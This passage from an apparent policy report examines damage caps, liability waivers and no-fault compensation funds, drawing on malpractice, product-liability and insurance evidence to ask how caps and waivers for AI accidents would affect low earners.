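The effect varied widely around that average. Patients whose juries had awarded no more than $250,000 in non-economic damages took home 19% more than they would have without MICRA, because the cap did not reduce their awards and their lawyers charged less. Families of patients who had died took home 44% less. People with economic losses of about $100,000 or less and jury awards of more than $1 million for pain often had the largest percentage cuts, and some lost two-thirds or more of their award.

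Low earners tend to have small economic losses, but so do retired surgeons, who have no wages to lose. RAND (2004) said that its study had not examined effects on different demographic groups. The study also covered only trials, whereas most paid claims settle earlier.

Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, compared how California's cap on non-economic damages affected women's and men's awards. She examined 131 verdicts for adults between 1992 and 2002 in which non-economic damages exceeded the cap, excluding injuries specific to one sex. By her calculation, the cap reduced women's average award by 48% and men's by 40%. Her averages for economic damages imply a wider gap, with reductions of about 58% and 37%, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

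In eight cases in which a child had died, the cap removed 80% of the average award, compared with 11% when the child survived, because a dead child has no future medical bills and almost no provable earnings. Finley also argues that caps hurt older people more, but her figures support this less strongly. The 18 older patients lost 35% of their average award, a smaller share than men of all ages lost, because the older patients' awards were smaller and so closer to the cap.

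Finley had been an expert witness against caps in two other states, and a trial lawyers' endowment paid for part of the research. Her sample contains only awards above the cap, so it cannot show how much women lose across all cases. Sex is also not a good proxy for income here. Women earn less on average, but Finley attributes much of the gap between men's and women's losses under the cap to the kinds of injury women suffer.

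The closest thing to evidence on income comes from Texas, which capped non-economic damages at $250,000 in 2003. David Hyman, Bernard Black and colleagues (2009) applied that cap to claims closed between 1988 and 2004. They estimated that it would have reduced payments after jury verdicts by 27% and settlements by 18%. The estimated percentage reduction was larger for unemployed people than for people with jobs. This is better evidence on poverty than any of the California studies provide, although some unemployed people have savings or a well-paid spouse.

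Studies disagree about whether caps reduce total awards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Litigation* reports that payouts fell by 15% to 35% in most studies and did not fall in some. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Unintended Consequences of Medical Malpractice Damages Caps* (2005) describes a study by the law professor Catherine Sharkey that found no significant, systematic reduction in juries' total awards and suggested that caps may push economic damages up.

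If lawyers respond to a cap by documenting lost earnings more thoroughly, the engineer has far more to document than the cleaner. Shepherd mentions that the average award may also have held steady because lawyers stopped accepting clients with small economic losses. Cases like the cleaner's would then no longer count towards the average.

### The cases lawyers refuse

Daniels and Martin (2018), in *Damage Caps and Access to Justice*, found that the Texas cap discouraged strong lawsuits as well as frivolous ones. Governor Rick Perry had said when he signed it that the state was removing lawyers' incentive to file frivolous suits. Daniels and Martin conducted more than 150 interviews with Texas lawyers who represented injured people, some before the cap and some after. Malpractice specialists had always been selective. One firm examined 300 cases for each one it accepted, and one lawyer spent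 over $100,000 in a year checking cases that he then declined.

After 2003, lawyers said they turned away clients whose claims they considered sound, because the cap had reduced the possible award while expenses stayed the same. Some took cases in Tennessee or New Mexico instead.

Daniels and Martin also surveyed Texas lawyers in 2000 and 2006, and sixty answered both times. Shepherd reports that these lawyers became less willing to take any of three imaginary clients with facial disfigurement and different economic losses. The drop was much larger for the clients with low economic losses. This comes close to testing the example of the cleaner and the engineer. However, the clients were hypothetical, Texas had changed other rules at the same time, and the lawyers had reason to dislike the cap.

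In *Do Noneconomic Damages Caps and Attorney Fee Limits Reduce Access to Justice*, Garber, Greenberg and colleagues (2009) asked 965 lawyers similar questions and likewise concluded that caps and fee limits make it harder for patients with good cases to find a lawyer.

Shepherd's own 2012 survey reached 259 malpractice lawyers who represented patients. About 77% rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened. The median lawyer wanted at least $250,000 in expected damages to take a case with a 95% chance of success, and at least $500,000 for one with a 51% chance. The lawyers most often named caps on non-economic damages when asked which reforms had made them less willing to take cases.

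These figures do not mean that nine in ten patients had good claims. Nearly half of the lawyers gave unclear negligence or causation as their main reason for rejecting cases, and about half gave low damages or high costs. Shepherd could not calculate a response rate, and she did not ask about clients' incomes.

She also estimates that 95% of malpractice victims will struggle to find a lawyer unless their damages are well above typical for their injury. This estimate is hard to accept as it stands, because she compares the lawyers' minimums with typical past payments, and most people who received those payments must have had a lawyer.

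Lawyers also consider a patient's earnings where caps play no obvious part. In one account ProPublica collected from patients' families, more than 20 lawyers declined the case of an elderly man who died after doctors misused a drug. His child wrote that nearly all of them thought the doctor was negligent, but that the man had no future earnings to claim.

Total malpractice payouts in Texas fell by 78% for non-elderly adults and by 80% for the elderly between 2003 and 2009. These figures come from a Cato Institute book quoted in *The Disparate Impact of “Tort Reform” on the Elderly, the Unemployed*, a fact sheet by the campaign group Center for Justice & Democracy. Hyman and colleagues had applied the cap to a fixed set of claims and predicted much smaller reductions. Cases that nobody brought probably explain a good part of the difference, although Texas's other new rules would have contributed.

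### Do caps make accidents more common?

A doctor who expects to pay less for a mistake has less reason to avoid one. But lower liability costs could prevent deaths by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper or by attracting more doctors to a state. Economists distinguish the level of care (how cautiously people do something) from the level of activity (how much of it they do).

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicles, from 1981 to 2000. States that capped non-economic damages had fewer deaths than the model otherwise predicted, while those that changed the rule on insurance payments had more. The paper estimated that all the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. In *Tort Reforms' Winners and Losers* (2008), Shepherd argued that women, children and the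 elderly fare worse than other groups under these reforms. A cap greatly reduces the cost of injuring people whose damages are mostly non-economic, so the incentive to protect them weakens the most.

Studies of hospitals give less support to caps. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) used millions of US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications of labour rose after states capped non-economic damages but fell where states restricted joint and several liability. They argue that doctors take more care when they must pay for their own share of the harm and can no longer leave it to a hospital with more money.

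Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted caps on compensation between 2003 and 2005. Preventable harm to hospital patients, such as infections and surgical errors, rose gradually in those states compared with others. The Center for Justice & Democracy quotes an estimate that caps are associated with a 16% increase in such harm.

The hospital studies are more convincing about care because they measure the harm that malpractice law is supposed to prevent. Rubin and Shepherd's total includes falls and drownings, which differ between states for many reasons. But only a broad measure like theirs could detect lives saved by cheaper products, so the hospital studies do not refute their finding. The other research on malpractice risk that Shepherd reviews is also mixed, and several studies of heart patients and births found no effect.

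### Where the savings went

Patients could recover some of what a cap on damages costs them if it made their care cheaper. That would require malpractice insurers to charge doctors less and doctors to charge patients less.

Finley found little sign that caps on compensation lower insurance premiums. She cites a 2003 report by Weiss Ratings, a firm that rates insurers, which found that caps cut the median payout by 15.7% but that premiums grew faster in states with caps. When Nevada introduced a cap in 2002, three large insurers applied to raise their rates by 17% to 93%. The insurer St. Paul reviewed 313 closed claims in Florida and calculated that a proposed cap would have affected four of them and saved it 1.1%.

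However, states tend to adopt caps when premiums are already climbing, which makes caps look less effective than they are. Finley acknowledges a study by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan in which reforms slowed premium growth by about 8%. Kenneth Thorpe (2004) found premiums 17% lower in states with caps. Doctors and insurers therefore probably shared the savings.

There is less evidence that any savings reached patients. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman (2017) studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, did not spend significantly less on hospital care after the caps, and it spent about 4% more on doctors' services and outpatient care. Medicare sets its own prices, so these figures mostly reflect how much care doctors provided, and prices for other patients may still have fallen.

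A more recent reform, a 2023 Florida statute, affected ordinary drivers. It halved the time limit for most negligence claims to two years and barred most claims by people who were more than half to blame for their own injuries. In 2025 the car insurer Progressive set aside about $950 million for credits to its Florida customers. It owed them the money because its profits had exceeded a limit in state law, although supporters of the 2023 statute credited that reform. Without the profit limit, Progressive could have kept the savings until competitors forced its prices down.

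### From statutes to AI contracts

A statutory cap applies to everyone whose claim it covers, including people who never agreed to it. If a legislature capped damages for AI accidents, even a cyclist hit by a self-driving car would lose part of the right to compensation, though no waiver binds them. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have similarly limited the claims of clients of doctors, lawyers and other professionals. It would have protected AI developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made while a professional was using their systems, if the developers published certain technical information.

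Existing caps can limit compensation for AI accidents in medicine. The cleaner's claim against the doctor who relied on the misread scan would fall under a malpractice cap, but a product liability claim against the software's developer might not, depending on the state.

Unlike MICRA's cap, caps in AI contracts apply to the whole loss. If a flat cap of $500,000 covered every kind of damage, the cleaner would keep 71% of the full award and the engineer only 53%, the reverse of the earlier result. The cleaner's unpaid loss would still be larger relative to income, at nearly seven years' wages compared with about three for the engineer. The finding that caps take a larger share of low earners' awards does not apply to AI contracts, but caps may still burden low earners more relative to their income.

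The kind of loss also matters. A cap on non-economic damages would not affect the $3,000 spent on tickets for the wrong month, because that loss is entirely financial. The cap would matter for someone disfigured by a self-driving car, or for the parents of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide. Like the families in Finley's child death cases, those parents would have an immense loss but few bills.

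The evidence on lawyers applies better to AI accidents. No lawyer could sue an AI company for a fee of $1,000, a third of a $3,000 claim, whether or not the company's terms limited the claim to $100. For serious injuries, a lawyer would probably need experts to explain why the system failed, much as a malpractice lawyer needs doctors. But a medical error usually injures one patient, while a faulty update can injure thousands of people in the same way. Lawyers could spread the cost of the experts over many clients, some of them poor, if the contract and the court's rules let those clients sue together.

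Developers' precautions also tend to protect many people at once. A surgeon could take less care with a cleaner than with an engineer, but the cleaner and the engineer might use the same AI model. If the engineer's lawsuit leads the developer to fix a fault, the cleaner benefits without suing. This protection fails when a fault affects only people whose claims are worth little to a lawyer, as might happen if an agent makes its worst mistakes in Haitian Creole.

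## The case that equal liability costs the poor more

Caps on compensation seem to hurt low earners more than others. But several legal scholars argue that full liability is also a bad deal for low earners, because every customer pays for it through higher prices while the largest awards go to the highest earners. If these scholars are right, a poor user might do better with a cheaper product and no right to sue.

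### One price, two awards

Suppose an AI-controlled lawnmower injures one owner in 12,500 so badly that they miss two and a half years of work. The manufacturer must replace their wages. Half the buyers earn $160,000 a year and half earn $40,000, and the manufacturer adds its average cost to the price:

| | High earner | Low earner |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation after an injury | $400,000 | $100,000 |
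| Expected compensation | $32 | $8 |
| Price increase | $20 | $20 |
| **Gain or loss** | **+$12** | **−$12** |

Each low earner subsidizes a high earner by $12. An insurer selling the same cover separately would charge the low earner $8 and the high earner $32, before its own costs.

George Priest made this argument in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), treating liability as insurance that buyers have to take with the product. Ben-Shahar, in *The Paradox of Access Justice, and Its Application to Mandatory Arbitration* (2016), credits Priest and several others with the point and explains why poorer buyers continue to subsidize richer ones. An insurer charges more to protect a larger income, but a shop usually cannot set its prices by what each customer earns. The subsidy remains in markets such as phone service, where rich and poor pay similar prices, but disappears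 where they buy different things, as with five-star cruises. A $20 AI subscription is like phone service in this respect.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, compares the price increase to a sales tax and says the increase tends to be largest on cheap versions of a product, which use poorer materials. The increase could also be larger for AI agents that run on cheap, error-prone models.

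Many losses, however, do not depend on earnings. Ben-Shahar accepts that medical expenses are in theory independent of wealth. If each injured owner also received $200,000 for hospital bills and pain, this extra cover would be worth $48 to the high earner and $24 to the low earner, and would add $36 to the price. The low earner would still subsidize the high earner by $12 on the extra cover, but would get back 67 cents of each dollar paid for it instead of 40.

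An agent that buys $3,000 of tickets for the wrong month costs its user $3,000, whatever the user's income. If rich and poor users lose the same amounts equally often, neither group subsidizes the other, though richer users may let their agents spend more.

### Who gets to court

Equal rights are also worth more to people who can use them. Ben-Shahar's main example is the right to sue in court, which many companies replace with arbitration. To sue, a customer must realise that the company did something wrong, find a lawyer and perhaps wait years for the money. He cites one study suggesting that only 3–4% of people can understand the language of contracts, and another concluding that employees who earn less than $60,000 cannot realistically sue their employers.

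Ben-Shahar also points to Brazil, where patients can sue for treatment under a constitutional right to health. A privileged minority brought most of the cases, often to get expensive new medicines, and the money came out of a fixed health budget. He admits that his evidence on who uses the courts is mostly anecdotal, although the interviews with malpractice lawyers in Texas support the same conclusion.

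Unequal access to compensation makes the lawnmower a worse deal for the low earner. If 80% of injured high earners obtain compensation but only 40% of injured low earners do, the cover is worth $25.60 to the high earner and $3.20 to the low earner. Both pay $14.40 more for the mower, so the low earner gets back 22 cents of each extra dollar. A contract that blocked all claims would save the low earner $11.20 on average.

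Lauren Willis replied to an early draft of the paper in *Another Myth of Consumer Law?* (Credit Slips, 2013). She described the price increase as a "litigation tax" and argued that the paper's blind spots led to unwarranted conclusions. The published paper includes a long discussion of class actions, which could help poor customers who would never sue on their own.

Ben-Shahar doubts that they receive much. Ford's settlement of a class action over rollovers in its Explorer could have cost up to $500 million, but only 75 of more than a million eligible customers signed up to redeem their discount coupons. That is a good argument against coupons, but an AI company already has its subscribers' card details, so it could refund most of the users affected by a faulty update without asking them to fill in a form.

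### Paying twice for the same cover

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, raise a different objection, which applies to buyers at any income. They argue that liability for widely sold products often costs more than it is worth, because most Americans already have some insurance against injury, and the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. For lawnmower owners to receive $20 on average, the price would therefore have to rise by at least $40. The low earner would pay that increase for an expected payout of $8, and even the high earner could expect only $32 back.

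Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, applies a similar argument to AI. He is the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and he summarised the argument on the institute's blog. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI companies because victims will struggle to prove negligence or a defect in a system whose decisions nobody can explain. Geistfeld replies that strict liability would often pay for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers, and that customers would pay for both. Customers would be worse off unless the added safety was worth more than the extra insurance cost. He objects to replacing negligence with strict liability, so his argument does not support waiving every claim.

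Cover is a duplicate only for people who are already insured, and the user with the wrong tickets has no insurance. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) point out in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that many people have too little insurance because they cannot afford more.

Even people with insurance can have large uncovered losses. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a driver called Jones who breaks his shoulder when defective brakes cause a crash. His insurance pays $30,000, but he still has $5,000 in other bills and $65,000 in lost income. He settles with the manufacturer for $60,000, of which his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer reclaims $10,000. The remaining $30,000 leaves him $40,000 short, compared with $70,000 if he had received no settlement.

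Polinsky and Shavell's own method shows how much such gaps matter. They use a standard formula for how much people dislike risk, in which the first dollars of cover are worth the most because they meet the most urgent needs. Someone with $200,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 would value the first $60,000 of cover at $1,481, compared with its expected payout of $600. They would value the last $40,000 at $499, compared with an expected payout of $400.

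The same formula gives very different values for the lawnmower's $100,000 cover, depending on the low earner's finances:

| Low earner's position | Value of the cover |
|---|---|
| No insurance, and only $150,000 from which to absorb the loss | $24 |
| No insurance, but able to spread the loss over $1 million of lifetime earnings | $9 |
| $150,000, and insurance that already covers $60,000 of the loss | $4 |

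The person in the last row might also save up to $4.80 in premiums if their insurer recovers its $60,000 from the manufacturer. But the person in the first row is better off paying $20 for the cover than having none, even though they subsidise the high earner. So the cross-subsidy does not prove that liability makes poor people worse off. If the cover cost $40, however, all three would be worse off with it than without it.

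Awards for pain complicate the argument. Polinsky and Shavell say that these awards make customers worse off by forcing them to buy insurance they do not want. They calculate that adding $1,000 to the price of a car to fund a 1% chance of a $100,000 award for pain would leave the buyer $366 worse off. But awards for pain depend less on earnings than other parts of damages do, so removing them would make the remaining awards more unequal. In practice, they can also cover financial losses that victims would otherwise bear. If Jones also had a $100,000 claim for pain and settled on the same terms, with his insurer still reclaiming $10,000, he would keep $70,000, which equals his uninsured financial loss.

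### Would free services still be free?

Anthropic claims that it would not offer its service without limits on liability. This is most plausible for free plans, since adding a $20 charge would end the free service. Ben-Shahar warns that mandatory rights can price poor customers out of a product.

The seriousness of this problem depends on what the service can do. If refunds for agents' mistakes on a free plan cost $60 per user a year, as in the earlier ticket example, the company would probably start charging for the plan or remove the agents. For a chatbot that cannot spend money, compensation might cost only 10 cents per user a year. With nine free users for every subscriber, the company could cover the free users by charging each subscriber 90 cents more a year. If free users are poorer on average, that subsidy would go from richer people to poorer ones, the opposite of the lawnmower example.

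These figures are invented, and AI companies do not appear to publish how much their waivers save them. Anthropic may be right about the cost of liability for agents with access to bank accounts but exaggerating it for ordinary chat.

### Accidents that never happen

The low earner can benefit without ever suing if the threat of lawsuits makes the lawnmower safer. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that this effect is large for widely sold products, because bad publicity and regulation already push companies to make them safe. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accidents did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87, and the vaccine did not become safer. A study of car deaths also found essentially no effect.

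Goldberg and Zipursky reply that these studies measured the effect of moving from negligence to stricter liability. None compared products with and without any liability, the comparison Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion requires. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. Aircraft makers have to prevent crashes to sell their planes, while biology and regulation leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms for a 1983 study and found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction.

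Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning applies less well to AI agents than to aircraft. A serious fault would attract publicity, since hundreds of millions of people may use the same model, but customers rarely know how often an agent makes expensive mistakes. No regulator inspects shopping agents as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects planes. Liability could still do harm by discouraging new products that are safer overall. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts may be biased against new kinds of risk. Such a bias could work against self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers but in stranger ways.

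Ben-Shahar concedes that deterrence may be the best argument for keeping access to courts. If a few lawsuits make a company behave better, every customer benefits, even if the money goes to rich claimants and their lawyers. But he worries that lawyers will sue the companies likely to settle, not the worst offenders, and that companies will respond with longer warnings instead of safer products.

The case for waivers also does not extend to third parties. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car received no discount for giving up the right to sue. Polinsky and Shavell themselves consider liability to strangers easier to justify, because a company does not lose customers when it injures people who would not have bought from it anyway.

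Income still affects who gains from protecting third parties. Ben-Shahar notes that when the law requires drivers to carry generous liability cover, poor drivers pay the same premiums as rich ones, although poor victims tend to receive smaller awards. Reducing that cover would save poor drivers money, but a poor cyclist who doesn't drive would lose protection without saving any money.

### A lower price for fewer rights

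A company could let people choose less protection if they want it. The manufacturer might sell the lawnmower at its original price without a right to compensation, or for $32 more with that right. Low earners who chose the basic version would save $20 compared with the shared price and give up $8 of expected compensation. High earners who kept the right would pay $12 more than the shared price.

In the United States, advocates for low-income minority groups once joined insurers in proposing a cheap car insurance policy with limited compensation. Ben-Shahar recounts that the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader successfully opposed it, arguing that it would take away poor people's right to full compensation for pain. The advocates had a reasonable case, since their clients had to buy car insurance and would have saved money on every bill.

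A customer who accepts an AI company's waiver may save nothing. The manufacturer in the example saves only $8 when a low earner gives up the right to compensation, so without much competition it might offer a $5 discount and keep the other $3. *The Access-to-Justice Myth* (Credit Slips, 2013), by the law professor Adam Levitin, challenged the assumption that customers pay for lawsuits. Ben-Shahar describes the objection as being that a company that raised its prices to cover its legal costs would lose customers to its rivals. Ben-Shahar answers that rivals face similar costs, so prices would rise by most or all of the cost in a competitive industry and by part of it in a concentrated one. His answer is standard economics, but he does not measure how much of the cost companies pass on.

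Around 2010, several large US credit card issuers dropped their arbitration clauses to settle a lawsuit. The CFPB's 2015 study of arbitration compared them with other issuers and found no statistically significant evidence that they had raised prices as a result. The study could have missed a small increase, and the issuers knew that the change might be temporary. Still, customers have little reason to assume that a waiver has made their card cheaper. Savings from caps on malpractice awards are similarly hard to trace to patients' bills.

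The same CFPB study found that fewer than 7% of surveyed cardholders with an arbitration clause knew they could not sue their issuer in court. Customers who do not know about a waiver cannot demand a lower price for accepting it. In *Rescuing the Revolution*, Croley and Hanson (1993) defend broad manufacturer liability against "contractarian" scholars, who would leave more liability terms to buyers and sellers. They argue that market failures make regulation necessary. A waiver that buyers neither notice nor value correctly is such a failure.

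Even an explicit choice may not reflect what people prefer. New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers accept a limited right to sue in return for cheaper car insurance. Drivers who did nothing got the limited right in New Jersey and the full right in Pennsylvania. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993) that about 20% of New Jersey drivers had the full right, compared with about 75% in Pennsylvania. A difference that large suggests that many drivers accepted the default without weighing the price against the protection.

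An optional waiver would be fairer if the company showed the prices with and without it side by side and made the customer pick one. The main AI companies do not offer individuals this choice, even on their more expensive plans.

### When each side is right

Whether the low earner gains from liability depends on three amounts:

**gain from liability = value of the cover + value of the accidents prevented − price increase**

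Four conditions determine these amounts. Starting from the original lawnmower, with no legal costs and cover valued at its expected payout, this is how far each would have to change on its own for the low earner to break even:

| Condition | In the example | Low earner breaks even if |
|---|---|---|
| How awards vary with income | High earner receives four times as much | Both receive the same |
| How accident risk varies with income | Same risk for both | Low earner is four times as likely to be injured |
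| How much of the cost reaches prices | All of it | 40% of it |
| How much liability improves safety | Not at all | It prevents 60% of injuries |

The last figure is based on an assumed injury rate of one in 5,000 owners without liability. At that rate, an uncompensated low earner would face an expected loss of $20, so paying $20 more for a safer lawnmower and full compensation leaves that buyer no worse off.

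Smaller changes can be enough when combined. If low earners received half as much as high earners, faced one and a half times the risk, and paid prices that included 80% of the cost, they would come out $1.60 ahead even if liability prevented no accidents. Such a difference in risk could arise if AI agents made more mistakes in the languages poorer users speak.

Legal expenses make the test much harder to pass. If they double the cost to $40, either no more than 20% of that cost can reach prices, or liability must prevent 80% of injuries. Equal awards or a higher risk for low earners would no longer be enough, because buyers as a group would pay twice what they received.

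Nobody appears to have measured any of the four conditions in AI accidents. The argument against equal liability is strongest when injuries mainly cost people their wages, victims already have insurance, and competition keeps prices close to costs. It is weakest when a widely used agent has a fault that its developer could cheaply fix, especially if most victims are third parties.

The wrong tickets fit neither description well. For a loss that small, a right to an automatic refund would be worth more to a poor user than a right to sue, as long as the refund did not raise the price too much.

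## Mandatory pools, compensation funds and other ways to share the risk

Someone has to pay for an automatic refund. Instead of leaving insurers to charge each user according to risk, a law can make users or companies share the cost. Governments and industries have tried five main designs for other kinds of accident:

| Design | Who pays in | Whose losses it covers | Incentive to take care | Cost to run |
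|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community rating: insurers must charge everyone the same | Policyholders | People who buy the insurance | Weak for policyholders | Low, but premiums rise if low-risk people leave |
| Residual market: an insurer of last resort | High-risk customers, with help from other insurers | People whom ordinary insurers refuse | Stronger if premiums follow risk | High for each customer |
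| No-fault fund: payment without proof of blame | Whoever owes the levy | Anyone with an eligible loss | Weak unless the levy follows claims | Low if the cause of a loss is easy to establish |
| Industry pool: companies cover one another | Companies in the industry | People whom members harm | Strong if the pool inspects its members | High, because inspections need experts |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Companies or people who could cause harm | People to whom they are liable | Strong if premiums follow risk | High when the parties dispute liability |

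### Charging everyone the same

Most community rating laws allow some differences in price. Since 2014, US insurers that sell health plans to individuals may charge a 64-year-old up to three times as much as a 21-year-old, and a smoker up to 1.5 times as much as a non-smoker. They cannot charge more for an existing illness.

For the 100 AI users, community rating would produce the shared premium of $180, which fails if enough low-risk users drop their cover. Something similar happened in New York after the state began requiring health insurers in 1993 to accept individuals whatever their health and charge them all the same price. Nobody had to buy insurance, so healthy people could wait until they fell ill. By 2013 only about 17,000 New Yorkers still bought their own health insurance, which could cost more than $1,000 a month in New York City.

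The federal Affordable Care Act then added subsidies for lower-income people and a tax penalty for going without insurance. New York announced that individual premiums for 2014 would be at least 50% lower on average. The state had kept community rating throughout, so the rule was workable once healthy people had a reason to join.

Evidence from Massachusetts supports this explanation. The state already limited how much insurers could vary their prices when it began requiring residents to have health insurance in 2007. Martin Hackmann, Jonathan Kolstad and Amanda Kowalski (2015) found that premiums in the individual market and the average cost of covering each insured person both fell significantly afterwards.

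Insurers may still be unwilling to cover people who are required to buy insurance. In the 1980s New Jersey required drivers to have car insurance and created a pool for drivers whom private companies refused. The pool charged these unusually risky drivers roughly ordinary prices, and private companies sent it more and more of them. It eventually insured about half the state's drivers and ran up debts of more than $3 billion.

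Banning a single rating factor, such as credit history, disrupts an insurance market less than requiring one price for everyone, because insurers can still use the other facts they know. If insurers covering AI agents had to charge every user the same price, low-risk users would leave unless the law made them buy cover or companies included it in the subscription, so that users could drop the cover only by giving up the agent.

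### Maryland's shrinking insurer of last resort

Maryland created its own car insurer, Maryland Auto, in 1972 for drivers who cannot get cover elsewhere. A budget analysis, the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Automobile Insurance Fund* (2026), shows how quickly such an insurer can grow and shrink. Its policies in force rose by 57% in 2023, and the next three years looked like this in January 2026:

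| | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in policies in force | +18% | −29% | −15% |
| Premium income | $122.7 million | $114.0 million | $89.3 million |
| Spending, including claims | $147.5 million | $134.6 million | $114.6 million |
| Spending per dollar of premiums | $1.20 | $1.18 | $1.28 |

Maryland Auto says it lost customers because its premiums rose and private insurers changed their rules on whom to accept. Many of those who stayed dropped optional cover for damage to their own cars, which reduced premium income further. Drivers who found a better policy elsewhere benefited, but the figures do not show how many went without insurance instead.

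A shrinking insurer still needs offices, staff and computers. Maryland Auto expected its costs other than claims and claims handling to stay at about $21.9 million in 2026 while its premiums fell by more than a fifth. Those costs would rise from 19 to 25 cents of each premium dollar. If it raises premiums to cover them, more customers may leave.

State law requires private insurers to contribute money when Maryland Auto's reserves fall too low. In 2025 they contributed $19.1 million, the first required payment since 1989. Maryland Auto expected the next contribution to add only 48 cents a month to an average $2,500 policy, because so many drivers would share the cost.

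In 47 poorer ZIP codes, Maryland Auto also uses an affordability index to try to keep the basic price of liability cover at or below 3.3% of the median household income. The state's insurance regulator objected that the index was unfairly discriminatory because income is not a measure of risk, and ordered Maryland Auto to phase it out by the end of 2027.

Although credit history correlates with poverty, Maryland lets car insurers use it, within limits, because it predicts claims. The regulator interprets the same principle as forbidding a discount for people who live in poor areas. The discount is also badly targeted, since a surgeon who lives in one of the 47 eligible ZIP codes gets it too. Maryland Auto has suggested helping low-income policyholders directly, which would require a new law.

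A separate division of Maryland Auto pays people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. It gets most of its money from fines on uninsured motorists. In 2024 it spent $7.0 million, of which only $1.9 million went to claims. The rest paid for handling claims, administration and recovering money from the drivers responsible. A small fund for the victims of uninsured AI users could easily spend most of its money on similar expenses.

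### Funds that pay without proof of fault

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information, and the net is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Tran, in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, favours such funds. Tran argues that neither negligence nor strict liability works well when many companies contribute to one AI system whose workings nobody can fully explain.

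Since 1974, New Zealand has run the broadest no-fault scheme. The Accident Compensation Corporation covers everyone in the country, including tourists, for accidental injuries. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Workers pay a levy of about 1.7% of their earnings up to a ceiling, employers pay according to the risks of their industry, and vehicle owners pay through petrol and licence fees. Taxes fund cover for people without earnings.

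The scheme pays for treatment and, from the second week off work, 80% of lost earnings up to a limit. A doctor or physiotherapist usually files the claim, and an injured cleaner doesn't have to persuade a lawyer to take the case. The corporation normally has 21 days to decide a simple claim.

This also removes much of the cross-subsidy from poor to rich that liability can cause. In the lawnmower example, a levy of 0.02% of earnings would collect $8 from the buyer who earns $40,000 and $32 from the one who earns $160,000, which matches the compensation each can expect.

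Critics often complain that New Zealand treats accidents far more generously than illness. A builder who loses the use of a leg in a fall gets 80% of their wages, while one who loses it through a stroke may get only a welfare benefit, which can depend on a partner's income. Māori also claim less often than other New Zealanders, even though they have the same rights and don't need a lawyer to claim. The Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme, has recently reported deficits of several billion New Zealand dollars. The scheme covers only injuries, so it would pay nothing for a financial loss such as tickets booked for the wrong month.

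The US Congress created a narrower fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, in 1986 after the surge in vaccine lawsuits. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against, or $2.25 for a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The programme covers medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain, a limit that does not rise with inflation. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails, so lawyers have less reason to turn away people with low earnings.

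The programme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and appeared within a set time. For other injuries, the claimant must prove the cause, often with medical experts on both sides. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years. Claimants have complained that the process is adversarial, although Congress meant it to be quick and generous.

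An AI fund could settle some claims as quickly as New Zealand's scheme does, but others could take as long as claims under the vaccine programme. It could settle the claim for the wrong tickets by comparing the user's instructions with the booking. Deciding whether months of conversation with a chatbot had caused someone's depression would be much harder.

### Pools that companies run

Nuclear power companies share the cost of a serious accident under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. Contributions for about 95 reactors could raise roughly $16 billion. The law limits operators' liability to the insurance and these contributions, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims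 for any damage beyond that.

Claims from the worst US nuclear power accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, did not reach the second layer of coverage. Insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses and lost wages soon afterwards. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites the nuclear record as evidence that insurers can price a danger with little data. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government study at the time put it at one in 20,000. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. They have reason to invest in these inspections because they face little competition, so a rival cannot easily copy their safety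 advice or lure away their customers.

CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses, in which private insurance pays first, then an industry fund, then the federal government. It also points out that the comparison is imperfect, because a reactor has a known location and a single federal regulator, whereas one AI model may run inside thousands of businesses across the economy.

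AI also has too few large developers to spread a loss widely. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. Raising $16 billion from the owners of 95 reactors costs them less than $170 million per reactor, but raising it from four AI developers would cost each of them $4 billion. If the accident bankrupted one of the four, the other three would owe more than $5 billion each.

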